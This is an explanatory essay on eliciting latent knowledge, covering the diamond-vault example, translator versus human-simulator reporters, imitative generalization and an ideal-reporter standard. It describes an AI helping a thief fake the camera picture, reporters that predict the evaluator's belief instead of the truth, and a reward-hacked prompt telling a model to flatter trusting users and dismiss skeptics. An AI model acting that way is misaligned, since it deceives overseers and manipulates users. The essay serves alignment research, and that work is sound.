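# Judging an AI's answers by what people would say after learning its concepts

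## What makes an answer correct when the AI thinks in other concepts

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) gave the problem its name. The paper came out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems in line with human intentions. Much of the difficulty is in getting the system to answer honestly at all, but it is also unclear what an honest answer would be. An AI may represent the world in concepts that people lack, even though people ask it about diamonds, illnesses and chairs. One proposal is that an answer is correct if a person who had fully learned the AI's concepts would endorse it.

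ARC's researchers explain the problem with an imaginary vault. It holds a diamond, along with many sensors and mechanical devices that can stop a thief when operated in the right combination. No human can do this, so the owner gives the job to an AI. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage that model rates highly. A person can follow some of these action sequences, but many are far too complicated, and for those the person can judge only the picture at the end.

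Because the ratings depend on what the camera shows, a plan that loses the diamond but leaves a convincing picture on the camera earns the same rating as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an introduction for lay readers, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. The thief doesn't have to outwit the AI, since helping him earns the AI the same rating as stopping him. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a stronger AI may get around any set of sensors.

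Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond after a plan is carried out, because a photograph will cover the camera lens. Its computation must represent the photograph somewhere, or the forecast would have been wrong, so the predictor has information that people lack. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the owner asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", a good reporter answers no, and the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

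### Two reporters with the same training score

To pin down what a good and a bad reporter would do, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of circles and arrows. Each circle is a variable, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what voltage a wire carries. An arrow from one circle to another means that the second variable depends on the first, and each circle comes with the probabilities of its values given the circles that point to it. To use the net, one sets the known values and computes the probabilities of the rest. The predictor sets the footage so far and the planned actions, and computes the likely future footage. A person who watches that footage uses a different net in the same way to form a belief about the diamond. Real models are surely messier than this, but Christiano and colleagues think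 a training method that fails even in this simple case shouldn't be relied on.

Let z be everything the predictor has worked out. The direct translator is a reporter that converts z into values for the circles in the person's net. It answers with t(z), where t translates the predictor's concepts into human ones. The human simulator is a reporter that keeps only the footage and the list of actions, the small part of z that a person would see, written v(z). It answers with what that person would conclude, h(v(z)), where h is the person's own reasoning from evidence to belief.

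The answers h(v(z)) and t(z) can be opposite. Suppose a person thinks beforehand that there is a one in a thousand chance that someone will steal the diamond and fake the picture, and that otherwise the diamond will stay put. Both possibilities predict a diamond on the screen, so the footage doesn't change the odds. Asked whether the diamond is still there, h(v(z)) is "yes" with 99.9 percent confidence. But if z includes a photograph over the lens and an empty pedestal, t(z) is "no".

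Training does not separate the translator from the simulator, because people can supply answers only for cases they understand, such as runs in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. In those cases what the person believes is also what happened, so t(z) equals h(v(z)) and both reporters score perfectly. A single human mistake in the training answers favors the simulator, which copies the mistake while the translator does not. A preference for simpler models may not favor the translator either. Christiano and colleagues note that although the simulator has to contain a model of a whole human mind, the complexity of that model stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the dictionary between the predictor's net and the person's may keep getting longer. Past some size, the simulator could well be the simpler of the two.

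Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of one that reports its own best guess. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this would happen, and it covers only methods that rely only on behavior. A method that examines the model's internals might not be subject to it. ARC's own work has gone in that direction. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes a search for mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, which could be used to predict how a model will act in new situations.

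### When the concepts do not line up

So far the translation t has been taken for granted, and in ARC's illustration it is easy. The person's net has one circle for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a circle for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. To translate, the reporter runs through the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's locations contains that position.

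This is a mild case of ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. Two ontologies mismatch when their concepts do not correspond, so beliefs must be translated from one to the other. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the 2021 work, describes learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

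In general, nothing guarantees that the dictionary will be so short. Training selects whatever net forecasts the footage best, and Christiano and colleagues allow that this net may not use the concepts "diamond" and "robber" at all. They imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology without ever representing what any individual wants. They worry most about a messier case, a model full of structure that predicts well but that people would not even recognize as concepts. They also concede that they have no precise account of what t should do, or even of why it should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the person's net must each match reality somehow, because both predict well, and that t links the two nets through those matches.

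It is hard to say how far real systems already have such concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will have to coin new words for machine concepts, and compares these concepts to the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warmth and coziness, sometimes including friendship, that has no English equivalent. The comparison can't establish how common alien concepts are, but it is useful because an English speaker can learn what *gezelligheid* is and then tell a café that has it from one that doesn't.

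Friedl and colleagues assume in their proofs that the AI and the people who question it share the same variables. They leave open what it would mean to answer honestly when a question maps to nothing in the AI's model.

### The endorsement standard

Under the proposed endorsement standard, an answer is correct if a human who had fully learned the model's concepts, called the idealized learner, would endorse it. In the vault, the learner can read the predictor's grid of positions as easily as a floor plan, so they look up the pedestal, find only air above it, and endorse the answer "no". The direct translator therefore passes. The human simulator's answers also follow a human's judgment, but it fails because the human it simulates has only the footage to go on.

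The standard makes sense only if "fully learned" covers both the predictor's concepts and its findings about this particular night. Someone who had mastered every concept in the predictor's net but could see only the camera picture would still say "yes".

*ELK Thought Dump*, an essay written in response to ARC's work, makes a related argument from the philosophy of truth. Nobody can compare a belief directly with reality, so a person judging an AI's beliefs can only compare them with her own. To do that, she and the AI need a common language, just as two people can agree that a tree is to the west when it is on one's left and the other's right. On this view, a good common language has to approximate "how humans would endorse thinking about the problem".

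Judging an answer by whether people would endorse it after learning the AI's concepts leaves open who does the learning, how they learn, and which question they answer afterwards. The learner could be the owner of the vault, a physicist, a committee, or somebody with far more time and patience than any actual person. They might study the model unaided or take lessons from it, and they might meet the concepts in one order or another. If the learning is path-dependent, meaning that the end point varies with the route, the same answer can be correct by one route and incorrect by another. Someone who has learned *gezelligheid* and is then asked "Is this café cozy?" may answer in the old sense of "cozy" or let the new concept affect the answer, though the person who asked had only the old sense in mind. Imitative generalization, a training proposal that tries to put actual people in something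 like the learner's position, has to face all of these choices in practice.

For some subjects, it hardly matters how we define the ideal evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the contrast between translator and simulator to motivate a method in which a language model is told during training how easily its evaluator is swayed, and then, in use, that its evaluator cannot be swayed at all. The method was tested on one-digit addition, with a reward that gave credit for agreeing with a user's wrong sums. The model accepted wrong sums 21.6 percent of the time on average, against 47.9 percent for a model trained on the same reward without the descriptions, although the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. Everyone knows which sums the ideal evaluator would mark as correct, but for a question that crosses two ontologies, somebody has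 to specify what the ideal evaluator knows and how they learned it, and the endorsement standard is one way to do that.

### Questions that already have an answer

Christiano and colleagues do not state the endorsement standard, but they come close to it when they say which questions a reporter has to answer correctly. They aim for narrow elicitation, which calls for correct answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answer is "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening". The judge in this phrase already has the concepts, such as a diamond being on a pedestal, and lacks only facts. The idealized learner lacks the concepts too, and has to acquire them before reaching a verdict. Christiano and colleagues' standard is safer because the judge's vocabulary doesn't need to change, but it covers fewer questions.

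This standard leaves out borderline cases of definitions, explanations of novel concepts, and events so far beyond human understanding that people could not ask about them. The reporter may attribute such events to chance. If Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say seven, "chance" is an acceptable explanation because people had no better one to begin with. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say Paris, it is plainly false that he said it because he learned it in school.

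The same approach deals with an AI that describes everything as constantly changing physical fields and so has no notion of a chair that stays the same. When asked whether this is the chair you sat on a minute ago, the AI should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair. If somebody has swapped it for a lookalike, the AI must not say that the chair has been standing there all along. If somebody has replaced the chair bit by bit, the question may have no clear answer, but it is still false to say that nothing happened to the chair. The approach treats questions about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, similarly, but with fuzzier boundaries.

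"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a reporter as failing only if there is a case in which the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better. We can partly test understanding by checking whether the model predicts what people would say about many kinds of hypothetical cases. The report has only informal criteria for "knew better", and leaves the final decision to human judgment until somebody solves the problem. It suggests that narrow answers may be enough, if they keep people safe while people leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

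Whether the endorsement standard can apply to the harder questions depends on what "correct" means. The evidential reading treats the learner's verdict as good evidence of an answer that is correct independently of it. Whether the diamond was on the pedestal was settled before anybody learned anything, so the learner could be mistaken about it. The constitutive reading says the learner's verdict is what makes the answer correct. The learner then can't be wrong, and which answers are correct depends entirely on how the learner and the learning are described.

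The two readings will rarely give different results about the diamond. ARC's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also describes an AI that builds a strawberry atom by atom, and it does not require an answer to whether the result is a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. On the constitutive reading, that question has an answer as soon as it is settled what the learner would say. On the evidential reading, the learner might answer with complete confidence even though there is no fact for the answer to be evidence of.

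## Giving people the model's knowledge and asking them again

Imitative generalization is a proposal to put real people in roughly the position of the idealized learner. Developers would search for the background knowledge that lets people answer hard questions, give it to them, and ask them the questions, instead of training a network to answer directly. Paul Christiano (2020) proposed the idea in *Learning the prior*, about a year and a half before ARC's report on the vault. Barnes (2021) named it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and explained it with photographs of dogs.

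In Barnes's example, the people who label the photographs know dogs but not breeds, and they have no guidebook. They have a set of correctly labeled photographs, D, and want labels for another set, D*. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some in D* stand on grass. A network trained on D may learn the rule that a photograph with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. This rule works for every photograph in D but fails for huskies on grass.

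Nothing in D counts against the white-pixel rule, so whether the network learns it depends on the network's prior, its tendency before seeing any data to favor some rules over others. This prior comes from the network's architecture and the details of its training. A person's prior is quite different, since people who know dogs don't expect a dog's breed to depend on the ground under it. The vault example has the same structure. D contains the runs that people understand, D* contains the rest, and the human simulator corresponds to the white-pixel rule.

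### How the search works

Christiano begins with easy cases. If D were small, a person could read all of it, learn from it, and label D* herself. If D* were too large for that, she could label a random sample, and a network could learn to imitate her on the rest. He trusts networks to do this because the remaining cases come from the same pool as the sample. The hard case is when D has billions of examples and the person has time to read only a few pages, so Christiano proposes finding the right few pages for her to read.

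Z stands for a candidate set of pages (lowercase z already stands for what the vault's predictor has worked out). For the dogs, Z might be a list of descriptions, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". The procedure has four steps.

1. People judge how plausible various candidates are before looking at any data. Few people could put a number on this, so Barnes would have them compare candidates in pairs. A network learns to imitate their judgments, which gives Prior(Z).
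2. People look at one photograph x together with a candidate Z, and judge how likely each label y is, assuming that everything in Z is true. Another network learns to imitate these judgments, which gives P(y | x, Z), the human likelihood.
3. A computer searches for the Z with the highest score, where the sum runs over all the labeled photographs in D:

   score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

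As the search reaches new kinds of Z, people judge samples of those too, so that the two networks never have to extrapolate far from their training data.
4. People receive the best Z found, Z*, and use it to label a random sample of D*. A network learns to imitate their labels and then labels the rest of D*.

The score comes from Bayes' rule. If the labels are independent of each other given Z, the probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(Z) times the product of the probabilities Z gives the labels. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Z* is therefore the candidate a person would find most probable if she could take in all of D, though no one looks at more than one photograph at a time. *Learning the prior* allows Z to include uncertainty, such as a statement that each infected person infects between two and three others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a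 review of the idea, treats Z* as the single most probable candidate, which is easier to make concrete.

The network in step 2 learns only to predict what a person would say given Z. It isn't trained to get the labels right, so a fact about huskies can raise the score only if it is in Z. In a simpler scheme, an AI would make predictions, write explanations, and lose points when the explanations look suspicious, but nothing would force it to reason the way its explanations describe. In the scheme with Z, the people's answers depend on Z, so a bad Z produces bad labels on D.

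The guarantee in step 4 covers only average quality. A network that gave a disastrous answer once in ten million cases would probably never give one during training. Christiano accepted this point when readers raised it, and he leaves the problem to other methods. He wants imitative generalization to make the right behavior typical on D*, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

### Two descriptions of a husky

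The prior can decide between two rules that fit the data equally well. Suppose D holds 100 photographs, and a person using either the wolf description or the white-pixel rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each. The likelihood sum is then 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5, for both. If people give the wolf description a prior probability of one in a thousand (a logarithm of −6.9) and the white-pixel rule one in a million (−13.8), the wolf description scores −17.4 and the white-pixel rule −24.4. The search therefore picks the wolf description, and a person who uses it will call a husky on grass a husky.

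The prior decides between the two candidates here because they fit equally well. But white pixels are easy to spot, and "looks quite like a wolf" takes judgment. If people using the white-pixel rule gave the correct label a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.9, its likelihood sum would be −3.0 and its total −16.9, and it would win. More photographs of the same kind would increase its lead. With 1,000 of them, its advantage in fit would be 75 points, while its disadvantage in prior would still be 6.9. In practice, a larger set would probably include a husky on grass, which would count heavily against the white-pixel rule. The prior helps against bad rules that fit as well as the good one, but it can't do much for a good rule that people find hard to apply. Barnes expects some good rules to be like that, since people learn breeds far more easily from examples than from written descriptions.

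There is some evidence that a human prior can be learned, at least for simple concepts. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) used a task in which people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to the same hidden set. A language model proposed English descriptions, such as "powers of two", and Ellis weighted each by a prior and a likelihood. He fitted the prior so that the weighted predictions matched the average ratings of eight people. With 50 to 100 proposals per problem, the predictions came very close to human ratings he had held back from the fitting. Writing the hypotheses in Python instead of English made the match much worse.

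Those descriptions are a few words long, and any of the eight people could have thought of them. A Z that contained what a powerful model knows would be enormous. *Notes on Learning the Prior* predicts that this size will cause more trouble for the prior than for the likelihood. To label one photograph, a person may need only a small part of Z, but judging how plausible Z is means judging all of it, including how its claims affect one another's plausibility. People are poor at assigning probabilities even to single claims about unfamiliar subjects, which is largely why they run experiments.

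### Knowledge as text

Barnes considers two forms that Z could take, and the simpler is a long text in ordinary language. She sees three problems with it. First, the text may be too long for anyone to read, though AI assistants might find and debate the relevant passages for the person. Second, searching over texts is hard because there is no gradient to show which small change to the words would raise the score. Third, some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at any reasonable length. A text that held everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and it is much less clear how to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

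The search problem has eased since 2021, because language models can now propose the changes. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method in which a language model repeatedly revises the written instructions another model follows. The method can do better than reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to earn more reward. It also beat the leading earlier method for optimizing instructions by more than 10 percent.

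Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, used the prompt optimizer GEPA to see what a flawed reward teaches a model. Reinforcement learning stores what the model learns in its weights, where nobody can read it, while GEPA has to write it into the instructions. In one of their three settings, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the reward favored agreeing with users who had followed AI advice uncritically before. The instructions GEPA produced told the model to check the user's history, confirm the suspicions of trusting users, and tell skeptical users that their suspicions were a cognitive error. Deleting such passages reduced the cheating and kept much of the legitimate improvement.

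In two of the three settings, however, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words, which is Barnes's third problem, but they also expect better methods to close part of the gap. Occasionally, phrases that looked harmless kept causing the cheating after the main description was gone, so a text can affect a model in ways that a human reader would miss. The experiment also differs from imitative generalization because a language model rather than a person followed the instructions, and the score included no human prior. A commenter who noted the resemblance in June 2026 knew of no empirical work on imitative generalization itself.

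The formula does appear in a related problem, with a language model in place of the human judge. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) starts from an answer and searches for a question that would lead a small language model to give it. Scoring questions only by how probable they made the answer often produced strings of nearly random tokens, some of which worked better than the real questions. Adding a prior, the probability that a language model gives to the question's wording, should rule these strings out, but with standard search methods it didn't do so fully. Readable questions came from a method that starts with a fluent guess and changes one or two words at a time, accepting a slightly worse fit. The results show why the prior matters and that it needs a good search method. But this prior rewards only fluency, so a fluent falsehood would pass, whereas imitative generalization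 needs people to judge whether Z is believable.

### Knowledge as an annotated network

The other form Barnes considers is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. People judge whether the network and its notes make sense as a whole, and they label photographs by running the network and reading off the parts that the notes describe.

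Barnes explains the advantage with the example of a blind person who has to label the dogs. If Z were only text, they would have to work through each image pixel by pixel to calculate where the edges are. With an annotated network, the network would process the image, and they could just check whether its detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats had fired.

The notes can be wrong. Someone could label the snow detector "husky", and the notes would predict the labels on D just as well. Barnes relies on the prior to catch this error. A person who saw the "husky" detector fire because of snow, and not because of ears, tail or coat, would reject the combination as implausible. This works if people can follow the connections. For a network whose parts match no familiar concept, it is unclear what notes would let a person use everything the network has learned, or tell whether the notes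 were true.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested how much information such notes carry. They approximated one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with a network of 32,768 features, only 32 of which are active at a time. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Another, Llama 3 8B, used the description and the surrounding text to predict how active each feature would be. When the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions, Pythia performed about as badly as it did with the layer's output deleted.

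The descriptions were so loose that the predictor marked about 20 percent of inactive features as active, which for 32,768 features means more than 6,000 false alarms on each word. Even a 1 percent error rate would have produced about 320 active features instead of 32. The model was small and the descriptions were very short, and more detailed descriptions might do much better. But a description that sounds right to a person may still leave out most of what the feature does, and the human prior mainly measures whether descriptions sound right.

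Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have since developed a richer kind of note. Their verbalizer takes a vector from inside a language model and writes a free-form description of it. A reconstructor then tries to recover the vector from the description alone, so the quality of the recovery measures how much of the vector's information the description captures. This is a much stricter test than asking whether a description sounds right. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the system still works, with little loss, on lightly retrained versions of the model. The reader of the description is again a network, though, so a good recovery doesn't prove that a person could use it. A description of one internal state is also not yet a Z, which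 has to help with cases that nobody has seen.

Christiano's view moved toward the annotated network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a later comment in which he wrote that he had first imagined Z as much bigger than a neural network, but now thought it would have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces. Irving, who also worked on the idea, thought in 2022 that Z would probably end up being the network's weights. If so, imitative generalization comes close to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without deploying the network. Barnes had pointed out the similarity, and said in a 2021 podcast interview that nobody yet had a version of imitative generalization that seemed likely to work.

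### When science is too slow

ARC's report sets these difficulties aside and considers whether imitative generalization would help even if the search worked perfectly. It discusses the method in reply to an objection about how people learn.

A reporter that answers as well as possible using only the concepts in the human Bayes net will miss any tampering those concepts can't describe. For example, a thief might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The natural remedy is to teach people about this property. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help people "do science", which includes every ordinary way of learning about the world, from reading books to running experiments. They assume the assistants are honest, although nobody knows how to guarantee it. People who had learned about the property could carry out the attack in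 the vault themselves and label the footage correctly. Training would then penalize a reporter that used only the old concepts.

Their counterargument is that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn than science. Gradient descent trains neural networks by making many small changes to the weights, each of which slightly reduces the error. It keeps any change that improves prediction, while science, as they use the word, keeps only changes that people understand. There is no particular reason for the two to reach the same knowledge with the same resources. They compare a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein shapes, with a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well cost far more to train.

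ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it. If people doing science can't learn everything the predictor knows within that limit, they won't understand some of it. A reporter that reasons with the best concepts people could learn within the limit would then match every training answer but miss an attack that can't be understood with those concepts. Christiano and colleagues present this only as plausible. They don't have a good argument that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they would accept one.

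### When the best model has no diamond

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science does, people could adopt what it finds. Imitative generalization would search over changes to the human Bayes net, using a network to predict what a person would forecast after each change and penalizing changes that people find improbable. It would select the best net it could find with the available compute, whether or not science could have reached it. A person using that net would know about the transistors and could correctly label footage that had fooled everyone before.

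Christiano and colleagues then raise an objection that they consider decisive in the worst case. They had hoped that the search would add transistors to the person's picture of the world without changing the concepts of diamonds and robbers. But the likelihood sum measures only how well a net predicts, and the net that predicts best may have no "diamond" node. A person who adopted it could predict every frame the camera will record and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room. Keeping the node wouldn't help if its meaning had changed, and could be worse, because people might not notice the change.

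The human prior counts against the strange net, since most people would find a picture of the world without diamonds unlikely. But as in the husky example, the prior counts only once, while the advantage in fit grows with every hour of footage. If the strange net predicts even slightly better per hour, its better fit will outweigh the prior given enough footage.

This objection would hold even if people could learn everything the model knows quickly and without effort, and it also applies to the endorsement standard. A person who replaced her concepts with the model's would have learned them as fully as anyone could, but the owner's question would no longer mean anything in her new terms. So the idealized learner has to keep the old concepts alongside the new ones and know how they correspond, and a search for the best predictions doesn't provide that correspondence. Christiano came to this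 problem through work on imitative generalization. ARC's remaining hope was that people who studied the net directly might recognize the right correspondence when they saw it.

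## Unlimited human study of the model as the best possible standard

A person who adopted the best predictive net that imitative generalization could find might still not know which part of it represented the diamond. Christiano and colleagues hoped she could find out by studying the net. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, a computer powerful enough to run it, and the renderer that turns its output into video. Discovering the program's rules on our own might have taken us tens of thousands of years. But if we could follow the program step by step while watching ourselves walk and talk on the video, the right correspondence between the code and ordinary life might "click into place" within a few years.

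If people would recognize the right correspondence quickly, developers could perhaps use that fact to train a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues wanted more than the hope that people would recognize it. They wanted a description of how people would do so for any net, and an argument that a team with AI assistants could follow the description given enough time, even though no team would ever have that much time. They had no such description, so they still had no way to get answers about diamonds from a net that predicts well.

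### An ideal human reporter

Abram Demski's 2022 proposal doesn't require anyone to describe in advance how recognition works. In *ELK Thought Dump*, he first considers a model of the world that includes the predictor. This model assigns probabilities both to events people can ask about and to every step of the predictor's computation. To translate, one conditions on the computation that took place and reads off the event's probability. But the model would have to cover worlds built from unfamiliar ingredients and assign a probability to "the diamond is on the pedestal" in each of them. Demski concedes that anyone who had such a model would already have solved the translation problem.

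So he falls back on the model that people have. Let P_H be the probabilities that perfect inference would draw from a person's own beliefs, and let z be the predictor's full computation, including the data it received. The ideal reporter answers a question X with

   P_H(X | z)

This standard and the human simulator both rely on a person's reasoning, but the human simulator gives that person only the footage and the list of actions, while this standard also lets her study the model without limit.

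Take the person who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of a theft with a faked picture. Suppose she finds a pattern in z and concludes that it would appear 99 percent of the time if the diamond were gone and once in 100,000 times if it weren't. The odds of a theft are then 0.001 × 0.99 to 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 99 to 1, so the ideal reporter answers that the diamond is gone.

The pattern changes her odds of theft only if she assigns it different probabilities with and without a theft. If unlimited thought gave her no view about whether the pattern goes with theft, those probabilities would be equal, and the ideal reporter would give the human simulator's answer.

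### The argument that no trustworthy reporter does better

Demski calls his proposal "a bit absurd", because it comes close to telling people to think about the problem as well as they can. He defends it roughly as follows.

1. People who study z without limit will consider every other way of getting answers out of it, including any rival reporter.
2. If there is a good reason to expect a rival to do better, they will find that reason and adopt the rival's answers.
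3. If there is no such reason, the rival's successes are luck as far as anyone can tell, and nobody could rationally trust it.
4. So no reporter that people could rationally trust does better than the ideal reporter.

ARC's worry that gradient descent may learn faster than science doesn't apply to the claim about unlimited study, since the ideal reporter can study without limit. The difficulty is that perfect inference removes slips, fatigue and poor memory but keeps the beliefs a person started with. If she gave some possibility a probability of zero, no pattern in z could raise it.

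Perfect inference may also be too strong. If the predictor's data included an encrypted message that the predictor never decoded, a perfect reasoner would break the code. Her answer might be true, but it wouldn't be something the predictor knew. Demski raises this problem for his larger model and says it is unclear how to allow enough reasoning for translation without adding knowledge the predictor lacks.

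People who think forever will also come across bad arguments that sound good. The defense works only if they eventually reject all of these. This seems a safe assumption for questions about a diamond on a pedestal, but less safe for subjects that clever people have argued about for centuries.

The claim about luck is consistent with sensibly trusting things we can't explain, such as a drug that has worked in large trials. A good record is itself a reason for trust, and the ideal reasoner can use it if she has the data. In the vault, though, a record wouldn't help much, because people can check only the runs they understand, and the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well on those.

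The remaining case is a rival that is right although people could never find a reason to think so. Demski expects any such case to be borderline, because there would be no argument that the predictor's supposed knowledge "tracks the truth". He takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false and would have believed it if it were true. It would be odd to credit the predictor with knowledge if nothing suggested that its belief depended on the facts. But there could be an argument that no human can follow, even with unlimited time. The defense treats that case as if there were no argument at all, and this is where it relies most heavily on human reasoning.

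Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that the ideal reporter is the best one people could trust, and it might still be wrong often. Demski admits that his argument is not much comfort to anyone who distrusts human reasoning, and he would much prefer a correct theory of how to extract what a model knows. He adds that if people could come to accept such a theory, they would have adopted it during their unlimited study, so it would agree with the ideal reporter. The ideal reporter is therefore a standard that a finished theory should match, but it doesn't help anyone find the theory.

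The argument is also about what people could trust, which fits the evidential reading better than the constitutive one. In the comments on his essay, Demski notes that a pragmatist, who takes knowledge to be roughly whatever scientists would eventually agree on, could go further and say that no predictor could, even in principle, know more than human science could learn.

### Who decides what the model knew

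To decide whether a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, ARC also relies on human judgment, guided by a list of informal criteria. In the vault example, the question is about something in the world, and "on the pedestal" is very different from "gone". People understand roughly how a missing diamond would show up. The diamond's position matters for the model's predictions, and some feature of the model's computation improves those predictions because it varies reliably with that position.

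Christiano and colleagues offer this list as evidence, not a definition, so an opponent may still argue that the model didn't really know. This did not worry them in 2021, because every training method they had considered failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. If researchers ever had to argue about whether a model "really" knew something, that would be a sign of progress.

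### Dictionaries that fit every answer

A reporter can be thought of as a dictionary that links each human word to something in the predictor's computation. A good dictionary should make the answers people have supplied, such as "the diamond is there in run 12", come out true. But a wrong dictionary can do this too. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that, in standard logic, any consistent set of statements is true under some interpretation if one is free to choose what the words refer to. A dictionary that linked "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs could pass if eggs happened to be present in the right runs.

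Some of these accidents disappear with more data. Suppose the predictor has a million internal features, each of which is on or off at random in each run, and people have answered yes or no for ten runs. The chance that one feature matches all ten answers is 1 in 1,024, so about 977 features will match by accident. With 30 runs, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

More data of the same kind can't rule out a feature that represents what a person watching the footage would believe, because that feature matches every answer people give. The dictionary also doesn't have to stay fixed. A reporter could work out what its teachers would say, then look for a reading of the predictor's numbers that makes the statement true, which would in effect make it a human simulator even though it has the form of a translator.

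This is a serious problem for any training method that rewards only agreement with people's answers. It affects the ideal reporter less, because a person with unlimited time can check whether the answers fit and also look at what switches a feature on, change the feature, and see how the prediction changes. If a feature responds to a theft only when the theft would be visible on camera, it doesn't represent the diamond's location.

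A concept's history can also help people work out what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in the 1840s and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Similarly, people who had watched a feature develop during training might know what it first responded to.

Demski tried to build a check of this sort into training. In another proposal in *ELK Thought Dump*, the reporter has to change the predictor's computation as if the answer to some question were different, and its answers to other questions must still make a plausible story. He then found that a bad reporter could get around this by writing a note of the change in one small part of the predictor, ignoring the rest, and simulating a person who believed the note. Such a reporter would look suspicious, because it would consult the same part whatever the question. Demski leaves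 open whether a training method could exploit that.

### Whether the hard cases have a true answer

Unlimited study can find an answer only if one exists. Suppose developers had a method that learned from the cases people can label and produced a reporter that never answered yes when the truth was no, and that correctly answered yes in at least one case people couldn't label. They could add the new cases to the labeled set and run the method again. If each run added new cases until none were left, the final reporter would be right about every case.

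That result is hard to believe, because some of those cases would require people to extend their concepts, and how they extend them depends on what they care about. If an operation turned a dog into its own mirror image, each organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. If the same thing happened to a diamond, its owner would have no reason to mind. Labels on ordinary dogs and diamonds don't contain this difference, so it is unclear how a method that learned only from those labels could account for it.

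One reply is that repeating the method can't create information. If the labels and the predictor don't determine how to treat mirror images, running the method a thousand times won't determine it either. The process could also continue forever with little progress. If the task is to sort essays by topic, for example, each round might add only essays that end in one more blank space than before.

Another reply is to give up the assumption that every case has a true answer. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and an AI looking for a plan to protect the diamond could choose one where the answer is clearly yes. The counterargument is that the reporter has to know when to say "ambiguous". To accept a diamond that somebody has moved or turned around but hesitate over a mirror-image dog, it must already know which changes matter to people.

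The ideal reporter has an advantage here over a reporter that learned from labels, because P_H includes what the person cares about. The person can work out that the dog will starve, and see that "Is the dog healthy?" now combines two questions that used to have the same answer. If she then chooses one of them, she is partly deciding what "healthy" will mean, so it is hard to describe her choice as evidence of an answer that already existed. The right label is still clear when a thief has simply taken the diamond, even though people may be unable to label such a case.

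### Having the standard and training to it

Even when nobody disputes which answers are correct, a training method still has to produce a reporter that gives them. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies to this step. They model the training environment as a causal diagram in which the reward can depend only on things the developers observe. They define an honest answer as the one the agent's own model of the world makes most probable.

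One example in the paper is an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If every label is right, an AI that reports whether the code works and an AI that predicts the engineer's opinion earn exactly the same reward in training, so by the theorem, training may produce either one. They differ later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes with a pattern that the AI can learn, then under the theorem's conditions, every agent that performs as well as possible is dishonest.

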